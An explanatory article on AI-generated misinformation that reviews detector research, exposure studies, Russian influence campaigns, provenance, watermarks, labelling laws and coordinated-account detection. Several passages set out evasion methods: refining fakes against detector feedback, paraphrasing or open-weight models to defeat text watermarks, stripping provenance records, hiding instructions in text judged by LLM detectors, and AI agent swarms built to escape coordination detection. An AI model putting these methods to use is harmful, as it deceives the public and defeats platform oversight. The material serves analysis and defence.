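In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a detector against each other for five rounds. In each round, the generator, a small language model, rewrote 500 real news articles, changing facts such as names, numbers or outcomes. The detector compared every article with three related ones from an archive of about 811,000. A language model then wrote an explanation of what had revealed a fake, and the generator received this criticism in the next round. The final detector's AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.76,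 depending on which generator it had trained against. A detector that trained for the same number of rounds against an unchanging generator reached 0.68 to 0.71.

The archive helped more than adversarial training did. Without the archive, the adversarially trained detectors had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.68. The archive made no difference when it held nothing similar to the article being checked. This fits the distinction between judging style and checking claims, but the test can't completely separate the two because all the fakes were machine-written and the real articles came from news outlets.

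These scores cover only the detector. Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) measured both the generator and the detector in *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, and the generator improved far more. In their system, one language model rewrites a false story, others debate whether it is true, and another judges it. After each debate, the system revises the generator's instructions to fix the flaws the debaters found. If the story fooled the judge, the system also adds a description of the generator's tactics to the detector's instructions.

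The researchers first tested the rewritten stories on five detectors that had no chance to adapt. For false stories, the detectors' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell by an average of 53% on Chinese social media posts and 34% on English celebrity news. The debating detector did adapt, but only slightly, with its recall on the rewritten stories rising from 17% to 22% in Chinese and from 45% to 53% in English. The generator gained less in a second round. One detector's F1 on the Chinese posts fell from 0.76 to 0.55 in the first round, then to 0.52 in the second.

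DeepSeek V3, the model that rewrote the stories, was also one of the five detectors, and it ended with the lowest F1 in both languages. On the Chinese posts, its F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.11. The researchers only asked it for a verdict and didn't train it as Zellers and colleagues trained Grover, but the result counts against the idea that a good generator can recognise its own work without such training.

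The contest favoured the generator, though. It could revise its work after each debate, while the debaters had no outside evidence to consult. Human evaluators found that 98% of the rewritten stories they checked kept their original meaning, so a fact-check of the original would still have applied. Since the system rewrote only the false stories, a machine-text detector might also have caught many that the five fake-news detectors missed.

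Propagandists can use the same loop. If they can see a detector's scores, they can judge which drafts are likely to get through, and explanations of its verdicts help them further. Ma and colleagues warn that their own system could help people write more deceptive misinformation. They recommend limiting how often anyone can query such a system, keeping logs and adding human review. Even if a platform keeps its scores secret, propagandists can still see whether a post stays up. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, expect AI agents to refine false content until detectors that don't change are of little use against it. Language models used as detectors also have weaknesses that simpler classifiers lack. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions to the model in the text it is judging, or plant false documents in the sources it searches for evidence.

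### Many accounts and unfamiliar models

A propagandist sees only what happens to a few accounts, while the platform sees every account. The platform can therefore combine evidence from many posts, as Chakraborty and colleagues suggest, and get good results from a mediocre detector. Suppose a detector flags 20% of machine-written posts and 2% of human ones, and its mistakes are independent. If the platform investigates every account with at least 6 flags in 50 posts, it will pick out about 95% of the fully automated accounts and only about 0.05% of the human ones. The Middlebury researchers reached a similar conclusion about their extremist models. Detectors were often wrong about individual texts but could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator.

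Each account a platform closes also supplies examples for training the next detector. The platform can then use that detector to recheck old posts, which the propagandist can no longer improve.

All this works less well if the propagandist uses a model the defenders have never encountered. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained a separate detector on text from each of many language models, then tested each detector on text from the other models. No detector worked on every generator. But detectors trained on a medium-sized model worked on larger versions of the same model, and a detector trained on several medium-sized models was more robust. This is encouraging for platforms, which can generate their own examples from any model the public can download.

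Other tests of unfamiliar models have also been fairly encouraging. According to The Gradient, Grover detected 96% of news articles by GPT-2 without having trained on any. When Ma and colleagues tried their detectors on fakes from GPT-5.3 Instant, which wasn't used in training, AUROC fell to about 0.69, still above the 0.63 to 0.67 of detectors trained against an unchanging generator. A platform has far fewer examples to train on when a propagandist privately trains a model on the campaign's own material, because the platform can't generate them in advance. It has to collect them from accounts it has already caught, and by then the campaign's first posts have been circulating for a while.

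## The case that reach matters more than volume

Some researchers would rather count views than the false posts that a filter misses, as pessimists do, or the machine-written posts that it could catch, as optimists do. A false article can't mislead people who never open it, so if language models mostly produce articles that hardly anyone reads, filters may not have to keep pace with them.

Total views of false posts equal the number of false posts, *N*, times the average views per post. In the simplest version of the volume argument, the average stays the same, so ten times as many false posts get ten times as many views. But if people will view only so many false posts, the total stays the same and the average post gets a tenth as many views. Between these two cases, total views could grow in proportion to *N*^*e*, with *e* between 0 and 1. A tenfold increase in false posts would then raise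 views by 26% when *e* is 0.1 and more than triple them when *e* is 0.5.

### The limited-demand argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue in effect that *e* is close to 0. More supply would increase consumption only if false content were scarce or if people wanted more of it than they could find, and they see no evidence of either. False stories cost little to make, many go unnoticed, and few are behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation. A small, very active group consumes most of it. Its members have the same access as everyone else but tend to distrust institutions or be strongly partisan.

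People who seek out false stories are also easy to satisfy, because the details of a story matter less to them than the broader narrative it supports. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are a plot can already choose from thousands of posts, and has no time to read another thousand. Simon and colleagues point to a similar pattern across countries. People can find conspiracy theories online almost anywhere, but the theories are more popular in more corrupt countries. This comparison is only suggestive, since corrupt officials may also add to the supply by spreading conspiracy theories themselves.

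On this view, more convincing misinformation wouldn't change much either, because most people rarely see any and because AI can improve reliable news too. AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content before people read as many extra false articles as extra reliable ones. For example, if someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, a 1% increase in reliable reading adds half an article, and false reading would have to grow by 50% to match it. But an extra reliable article about football doesn't cancel out an extra false one about a cancer cure, so harm could grow long before that point.

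Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle to tailoring misinformation to each reader is the cost of reaching people, which cheaper writing doesn't reduce. In the studies available to them in 2023, targeted political messages had small effects that depended heavily on context. They set aside the possibility of chatbots befriending people and later misleading them, which they considered speculative.

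In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) apply the argument to the 2024 elections. They conclude that generative AI did not have the outsized effect many commentators had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, though it comes from a single year in which few campaigns had much experience with the technology.

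Most of the evidence in the 2023 article comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and Simon and colleagues accept that AI might do more damage elsewhere. They also give journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals much of the credit for how rare misinformation is in those countries. If they are right, people there could consume more misinformation without these professionals' work.

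### Social media use and judgement

If social media exposed most people to enough misinformation to confuse them, heavy users should be worse at telling true claims from false ones. Li, Bond and colleagues tested this on two groups of Americans in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026). They surveyed one group five times around the 2020 presidential election and the other seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic, between December 2020 and June 2021.

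Before each survey, the researchers chose true and false stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. Participants rated a statement from each story on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers converted these ratings into a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as with AUROC. Participants averaged about 0.75.

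People are poor at remembering how long they spend online, so the researchers also used tracking data from participants who had agreed to share it. They had usable records of app and website use for 624 people in the election study and 1,010 in the pandemic study. Because they surveyed the same people repeatedly, they could check whether a person's score fell in periods when that person used a platform more.

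It did not fall significantly for Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram, even among people who called the platform their most important source of news. The only significant results were that people who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both studies, as did people who reported using Twitter more in the pandemic study. Neither result appeared in the tracking data, and Li and colleagues suspect that both come from errors in how people report their own use.

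Experiments in which people give up Facebook have also had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which a month away made people's political knowledge less accurate. In another, from 2020, people who left knew less about current events but were somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones.

All this counts against the idea that social media makes people in general more gullible. It is weaker evidence about misinformation, because Li and colleagues measured time on each platform and not which posts people saw. Harm to a few people can also be invisible in an average, which matters here because, according to the limited-demand argument, a few people see most of the false posts. If heavy use lowered the score by 0.1 for 2% of people and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.002, far too little for a study of about 1,000 people to detect. The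 data also predate ChatGPT and come from a period when journalists were warning the public about false claims unusually often.

### What people see on six platforms

Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, has measured exposure more directly. With a Spanish university and several other organisations, it runs SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project that estimates how much of what people in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain see on six platforms is misinformation. The project took its first measurement in spring 2025, and Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers October 2025.

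The researchers started with about 100 search terms in each language, on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were terms that often appear in misleading posts, such as "vaccine side effects", or that reliable sources seldom use, such as "climate scam". In the October round they collected about 3.3 million posts, with 18 billion views in total, and used a language model to remove posts unrelated to public affairs.

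They drew 500 posts per platform in each country from what remained. They weighted the draw by views, so a video with 1 million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. A million unread posts would therefore hardly affect the result, so it measures reach rather than volume.

Professional fact-checkers then classified each post, with a second fact-checker reviewing some of them. Science Feedback calculates prevalence as

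prevalence = misinformation / (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

where the unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The fact-checkers also recorded whether each false post contained images or video that AI had visibly generated. In the table, the last column multiplies the two before it.

| Platform | Prevalence of misinformation (95% confidence interval) | AI-made share of the misinformation | AI-made misinformation as a share of posts |
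|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | none found | none found |

In the first measurement, prevalence was about 20% on TikTok and 8.5% on YouTube. It changed little on the other platforms.

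These figures can be consistent with the claim that people see very little misinformation, because the two have different denominators. SIMODS covers only topics that attract a lot of misinformation, and people mostly use TikTok for other things. If those topics made up 5% of what TikTok users watched, misinformation on them would make up about 1.25% of their viewing. Prevalence also depends on which posts the formula includes. It leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without stating a clear falsehood. Adding them to the denominator would lower TikTok's figure from 25% to about 19%. Counting them as part of the problem, as Science Feedback does in a separate measure, raises it to 43%.

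The confidence intervals account for sampling error and disagreements between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms. A list with fewer terms like "climate scam" would probably have found less misinformation, so comparisons between platforms or between the two rounds are more reliable than any single percentage. However, TikTok and YouTube, where prevalence rose, gave Science Feedback access to data through their programming interfaces for the second round, and it notes that making the results comparable took additional effort. Any remaining differences in data collection between rounds could account for part of the rise.

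SIMODS also can't show whether a small group watches most of the false videos, because it counts views rather than viewers. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos on these topics, and a quarter of those videos are false. Everyone might have seen 25 false videos, or 250 people might have seen only false videos and the rest none. Prevalence is 25% either way. Simon and colleagues would expect something closer to the second pattern, which would be less alarming for the public as a whole but much worse for those 250 people.

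### How much of it is AI-made

On TikTok, AI-made misinformation made up about 6% of the sample in October 2025, slightly more than the 5-point rise in misinformation since the spring. AI could therefore account for all of that rise, and for more than half of the rise on YouTube. But the first measurement didn't record AI use, so nobody can tell how much of the AI-made material was additional. Some of it may have replaced false videos that people would otherwise have made without AI, as the limited-demand argument predicts.

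One YouTube video in the sample shows how easy that kind of replacement is. In it, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated character with a white coat and fake diplomas, tells viewers that honey raises testosterone in humans, which no solid evidence supports. The channel posts only videos of her. It had 27,800 subscribers, and this video had 61,700 views. People have long made claims like this about honey and lemons, but a channel no longer needs an actor to make them look like medical advice.

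More than half of the AI-made misinformation on both TikTok and YouTube was about health. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation was visibly labeled as AI-made.

The AI figures are probably too low, because the fact-checkers looked only for images and video. They didn't try to identify AI-written text, which is much harder to recognise by eye. This also makes platforms difficult to compare. X has far more text than TikTok, so its 4.4% may reflect the exclusion of text more than how much AI content its users post.

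If AI had increased the demand for misinformation, the accounts that post it might be gaining followers unusually fast. Science Feedback compared accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation with credible ones between March 2025 and February 2026. On X, the unreliable accounts grew by 1.4% a month and the credible ones by 0.4%. On TikTok, where AI-made misinformation was most common, the credible accounts grew faster, by 4.3% a month against 1.6%. There was no significant difference on the other four platforms. These figures don't suggest a general surge in demand, although unreliable accounts get more engagement for their size on every platform except LinkedIn.

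### Harm from a few posts

Views are an imperfect measure of harm. A fake investment video that reaches 500 people and empties one bank account can do more damage than a silly AI-made picture with a million views.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 items that AI had generated or altered. People in the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of the items substantively misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a model to estimate what the false claims could lead to, either directly or when people repeatedly encounter similar claims. By this estimate, 46 items, or 41%, had substantive potential to contribute to harm such as violence, fraud or damage to health, and the other 66 had little or none.

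The study gives some support to both sides. Most of the items were close to harmless, even though fact-checkers had found them worth examining. But where the researchers identified a possible harm, it could often affect a large part of society, for example by contributing to unrest or changing attitudes to climate policy. The researchers were judging what might happen and did not record actual effects. Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot, so the 41% doesn't apply to AI-made misinformation in general.

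Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now accounts for nearly a quarter of everything the charity fact-checks. This is close to the AI-made share of misinformation on TikTok, but probably by coincidence. Fact-checkers choose what to check according to how far a claim has spread, how much harm it might do and whether they can settle it, and a fake video of a politician is an obvious candidate. The figure is therefore a better guide to their workload than to what the public sees.

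### A propaganda site before and after AI

SIMODS measures views without counting how many false posts exist. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measures output rather than views. It compares what the website DC Weekly published before and after it adopted AI. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation.

At first the site copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, usually changing little except the name of the source. On 20 September 2023 it began using a language model from OpenAI to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers know what the operators asked for because the operators sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes. According to one note, the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Other notes contained scores for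 the importance of stories, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose what to publish.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had slumped in the two months beforehand, so Wack and colleagues compared against a busier earlier period to avoid exaggerating the increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about guns, crime and international news. The war between Israel and Hamas began soon after the switch, but the increase in stories about guns and crime remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

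To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the website started using AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't significant, and readers found the website equally credible.

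The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, so AI may not explain all of the extra output. Still, they published much more text with no obvious loss of quality, as pessimists expected. But Wack and colleagues counted articles, not readers, so nobody knows whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in 2.4 times as many visitors or no extra visitors at all.

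Most of the articles may have served their purpose even if nobody read them. Wack and colleagues think they were mainly there to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that people would believe the just over a dozen invented stories published among them, which were mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The rest of the site was largely other outlets' news with a new slant.

DC Weekly shows why counts of AI-written websites and posts need careful handling. Such a count would include thousands of the site's rewritten articles but would not show that a dozen or so invented stories mattered most. It would also include accurate product descriptions that a company wrote with a language model.

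Many of these counts come from companies that sell detectors. They have an interest in large numbers, and even an honest count can be misleading if it ignores the detector's errors. If only 1% of websites were AI-written, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag 2.88% of them, almost three times the true share. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this:

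true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here the correction gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. The same errors matter much less when AI-written text is common. If half of all websites were AI-written, the detector would flag 46%. But the correction works only if the error rates from the company's tests also hold for the websites it counts, and they may not if those websites use newer models. SIMODS avoids much of this problem by starting with posts that fact-checkers have found to be false, then checking them for signs of AI.

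### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

One of the invented stories on DC Weekly claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. It was part of Storm-1516, a campaign that researchers attribute to Russian-aligned actors. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured what happened on X after the campaign released this story and ten others between July 2023 and December 2024. All 11 accused Zelenskyy or his wife of buying expensive things, such as a vineyard and a Bugatti.

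Stories like these are unusually easy to trace. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together before July 2024, and it is difficult to discuss the story without using the word "Bugatti". For each story, the researchers calculated what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy or his wife also contained the story's keywords. They compared the four weeks before the story appeared with the week of its release and the four weeks after.

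Before the release, the keywords appeared in less than 0.1% of the posts. They appeared in 7.5% on average in the week after it, and in about 1% the following week. Linvill rounded the 7.5% to 8% in an interview that Jackson and Hendrix published. X users wrote around 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.5% of a typical week's total is roughly 39,000 posts. The stories also accounted for about 5% of Google searches about Zelenskyy in the first week, 2.5% in the second and just under 1% in the third.

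According to the limited-demand argument, people who already thought Zelenskyy was corrupt would have found something else to post about him, and the Bugatti story merely gave them a new example. Warren and colleagues tested this by having a language model look for any suggestion of corruption in 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple. If the new stories had only displaced older accusations, the share of such posts would have stayed at around 10%. It rose to about 17% in the week of release, then fell back to its usual level.

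The language model missed many accusations. Compared with human labels on 299 posts, its precision was 87% but its recall only 58%. If those rates held for the whole sample, the usual share of corruption posts was closer to 15% than 10%. The rise in that share is more reliable than its level, as long as the model was no better at spotting the new stories than the old accusations.

The false stories added to the talk of corruption, but not for long. An extra 6.8 percentage points in 11 of the study's 78 weeks raises the average over the whole period by about 1 point, from about 10.2% to 11.2%. But those 11 stories were only 17% of the campaign's known output. The campaign released roughly one story a week on various subjects, and Warren and colleagues estimate that it could have sustained a share of 7 to 10% of the conversation about its targets if its other stories did as well. That is a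 big assumption, because stories with memorable props such as yachts and Cartier jewellery may spread better than most, and researchers are more likely to hear about the ones that succeed.

People can also talk about a story without believing it. The keyword counts include people who mocked the claims or asked whether they were true, and the searches may have come from people checking them. Warren and colleagues accept that earlier studies found no effect of such campaigns on voting or political attitudes, but argue that a campaign can succeed without changing minds if politicians think their supporters care about an issue. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the US Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid for Ukraine, but she may have opposed the aid anyway.

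Storm-1516 got its results with very few stories, which supports the view that reach matters more than volume. The French government agency Viginum studied 77 of the campaign's stories and found that it got its reach mainly by paying influencers with large followings. Viginum found no widespread use of bots. This fits Simon and colleagues' point that distribution is the expensive part. The campaign fits less well with their view that misinformation mostly serves an existing demand, since for a week at a time it got people to talk about corruption more than they otherwise would have.

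A story a week is also few enough for people to check by hand. Fact-checkers examined nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly, but little of their work appeared on X. Posts supporting the claim that Zelenskyy was corrupt made up 10.3% of the sample, while posts debunking it made up 0.3%. The campaign has also continued, as Linvill told Jackson in the December 2026 interview that it had put out new stories the week before.

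## The case for checking origin and behaviour instead of content

Storm-1516 got most of its reach from paid influencers, and a filter that checks only the text of its stories could miss the payments. Some researchers therefore want platforms to put less effort into judging what posts say and more into finding out where files come from and who is promoting them. A language model can reword a false claim for a fraction of a cent, but it can't forge a camera maker's digital signature or supply the phones and internet connections that a thousand fake accounts need. Loth and colleagues conclude that future filters will have to recognise how AI agents behave.

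### Signed records of a file's origin

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials. Content Credentials are based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google and Meta.

When the camera saves the picture, it writes a record of facts such as the time and the device. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the record and the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera, and attaches a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms who owns the key. The owner is usually the company that made the camera, so the signature identifies a product, not the photographer.

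If the photographer brightens the picture, the editing program adds a second record that describes the change and refers to the first, then signs the new record with its own key. AI generators can attach the same kind of record, with a field showing that a model made the image.

When someone uploads the picture, the platform recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. If they differ, the picture changed after it was last signed. The platform then checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If all three checks pass, the platform can label the picture as AI-made if the record shows that a model made it.

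Changing the record breaks the signature, but a forger can avoid the check altogether by removing the record, which takes only a screenshot. Platforms can also lose the record when they process an upload. In a *Washington Post* test described in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the Content Credentials on an AI-made video. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to read. Platforms can't treat a missing record as suspicious, because most ordinary photographs have never had one.

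A second signal inside the image can help when the record is gone. For an experiment on labelling, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) listed the signals in files from several generators. An image from ChatGPT had both Content Credentials and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. An image from Grok, the chatbot on X, had only the credentials, so deleting them would have removed every signal the researchers found. Companies can also stop using visible marks. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that Google's Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring but no longer did so in October.

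Provenance data can also expose people who need to stay anonymous, such as activists and whistleblowers, if it includes their name or location. According to Loth and colleagues, a December 2025 version of the C2PA standard extends provenance records to live video and plain text. But text is harder to protect because anyone can copy the words without the record.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, green and red. It then makes the green tokens more likely.

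A typical watermark setting multiplies the odds of picking a green token by 7.4. If green and red would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks green 88% of the time. If only one name fits the sentence, and that name is red, the green tokens might have a combined probability of only 0.1% before watermarking. The model still picks red more than 99% of the time, so the watermark rarely changes names and figures.

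Anyone with the key can test a text without having the model. A program works out the colour of each token and counts the green ones. A person who has never heard of the watermark will use about half green tokens by luck. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the test is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the usual size of chance variation. A human text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If a text has 140, *z* is 5.7, and the chance of a human text having that many is less than one in 100 million.

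Short posts give much weaker evidence. If 28 of the 40 tokens in a post are green, the share is still 70%, but *z* is only 2.5, and about one human post in 120 would have at least that many. On a platform where people wrote 1 billion posts of this length a day, more than 8 million would look watermarked. The test is also weak on formulaic text, where the model rarely has a choice of words.

Rewriting weakens the watermark because each token's colour depends on the token before it. If a paraphrasing program replaces half the tokens at random, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs survive. About 70% of the tokens in the surviving pairs are still green, compared with 50% of the rest, so the whole text is about 55% green. A 200-token text would then have about 110 green tokens, a count that human text reaches about 9% of the time. Restoring the original level of certainty would take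 about 3,200 tokens, 16 times as many.

Propagandists can also avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. The program that favours green tokens runs alongside the model, so they can leave it out. Musser's propagandists could escape a company's monitoring in the same way.

Another difficulty is that a platform needs a key for every generator whose text it wants to recognise, and the more widely companies share their keys, the more likely they are to leak. Someone with a key could test drafts until one escaped detection, or write a text full of green tokens so that it was wrongly attributed to another company's model.

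### What audits of AI labels found

Provenance data and watermarks help users only if platforms read them and show the result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in 2025 by publishing 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

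Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Some of these failures look easy to fix, because the images were marked but the platforms were looking for a different kind of mark. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the press industry body IPTC, breaks the March results down by generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Meta marked its images in a different format, a standard field for photographs that the IPTC maintains. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't.

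The audits used uploads that the auditor hadn't tried to disguise. Labels are rarer on the misinformation that people post. In the European sample described earlier, Science Feedback found that only about one in six AI-made misinformation posts had a visible label. These posts had drawn about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. The two kinds of study aren't strictly comparable, but some of the gap may come from people who remove the marks or use generators that don't add any.

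At these rates, a missing label is only weak evidence that an image is real. If 100 of 1,000 images in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 33 of them, 67 of the remaining 967 are still AI-made. Labelling has reduced the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made only from 10% to about 7%. A user who assumes an unlabelled image is real will be wrong more often than they expect.

Platforms can label more AI content by running classifiers on files without marks, as Pinterest does. But classifiers sometimes mistake human work for AI, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal wrong labels. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-made.

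Meta has also begun to rely more on users. Instagram now puts more of the duty to label AI images and videos on the people who post them, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026). Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026) reports that Facebook is changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. The limit gives honest users a reason to add labels but is less effective against dishonest ones, because Facebook can only demote an unlabelled post if it can detect in some other way that AI made it.

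### Labelling laws in California and the European Union

Most of this labelling was voluntary until 2026. California and the European Union wrote their rules independently, but Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026) notes that core duties under both came into force on 2 August 2026.

California's AI Transparency Act requires the companies behind large generators to put provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems make. They must also give users the option of a visible label and offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The act doesn't cover text. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will require large platforms to show users the provenance data in a file and forbid them to knowingly strip it.

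Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does cover text. Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or who publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was used. Text is exempt from this disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, two years before Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission published its guidelines on the article on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the deadline (DLA Piper, 2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*.

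Both of Indicator's labelling audits took place before these duties began, so they can't show whether the laws work. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator interprets both laws as requiring companies to provide a public detection tool. In an early test in August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. General chatbots are no substitute, since most of those that Ahmed and colleagues tested couldn't recognise AI-made images.

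Even if AI companies fully complied with marking rules, some machine-generated text would still be unmarked. A propaganda agency that runs an altered open-weight model on its own computers has no reason to add a mark, and regulators may never identify the agency.

### How platforms connect accounts

A program can detect accounts that secretly work together even when each of their posts looks ordinary. It first lists the links, images and phrases that each account has posted, with the times. It then compares accounts in pairs and gives rare matches more weight, since thousands of strangers may share the same front-page story. It connects the pairs that match too often for chance to explain, and looks for groups in which most accounts are connected to each other. Investigators then examine those groups.

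A rough calculation shows why a few rare links can be enough. If a million accounts each shared five links picked at random from 5,000 obscure ones, about 2,400 of the roughly 500 billion pairs of accounts would have exactly three links in common, and probably none would have all five. If 50 accounts shared the same five links, coincidence would be a very poor explanation.

Real people can also share the same links, post at the same time and use the same wording. Supporters of one football club read the same websites and post when their team scores, and members of a genuine campaign often paste a message that the organisers wrote. Investigators therefore need evidence that someone is hiding who controls the accounts.

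Only platforms can see much of the evidence about an account's origin and behaviour. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) lists internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections between accounts as examples. Outside researchers have a different advantage, because they can follow a campaign from one platform to another.

### AI swarms

Older fake accounts were easy to connect because their operators reused text to save time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI agents that wouldn't need to reuse text. Each agent would run an account with a lasting identity and a memory of its earlier conversations. The agents would pursue a common goal with little human supervision, varying their tone and content and adjusting to how people responded.

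Such a swarm would weaken all the signals in the previous example. Its accounts could express one claim in a thousand ways, cite different links and post at hours that suit their supposed jobs and time zones. Most of their posts could be about football or cooking. Loth and colleagues describe the change as a shift from abundant content to abundant coordination, in which computing power limits a campaign more than labour does.

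A swarm can't hide everything, because its accounts must coordinate in some way to promote something together. Suppose each of 200 accounts normally posts about electricity prices twice a week, and the operator doubles that rate. One account would post four or more times by chance in about one week out of seven, so its increase wouldn't stand out. But the total for all the accounts would rise from about 400 posts a week to 800, while chance would usually move it by only about 20.

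The platform can see this jump only if it knows which 200 accounts to count together, and their posts are designed to give few clues. Real people also start posting about electricity all at once when their bills go up. Logins, devices and payments may be the best remaining evidence, but a careful operator can spread those out too, at a cost.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unlikely coordination and to test their detectors on simulated swarms. Their article is a forecast, so it doesn't show how well a swarm would do against a platform looking for one.

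### X's network of 200,000 accounts

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, and took it down. Only 200 of the accounts, or 0.1%, were posting about American AI and energy policy. According to DiResta, their subjects included electricity prices, strain on the power grid and data-centre companies that profit at consumers' expense.

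These subjects show why checking behaviour appeals to platforms. Many Americans sincerely worry that data centres will raise their bills, and a filter that judged content would have had to decide whether they were right. X could act against the network without deciding that, because the accounts were inauthentic.

The takedown shows that a platform can connect accounts on a very large scale, but reveals much less about whether those accounts influenced anyone. DiResta compares it with six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the American midterm elections of 2022. Twitter, as X was then called, gave outside researchers the networks' posts after removing the accounts. Of 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. Signals such as logins may also show which country a network operates from without showing who runs it or whether a government gave the orders.

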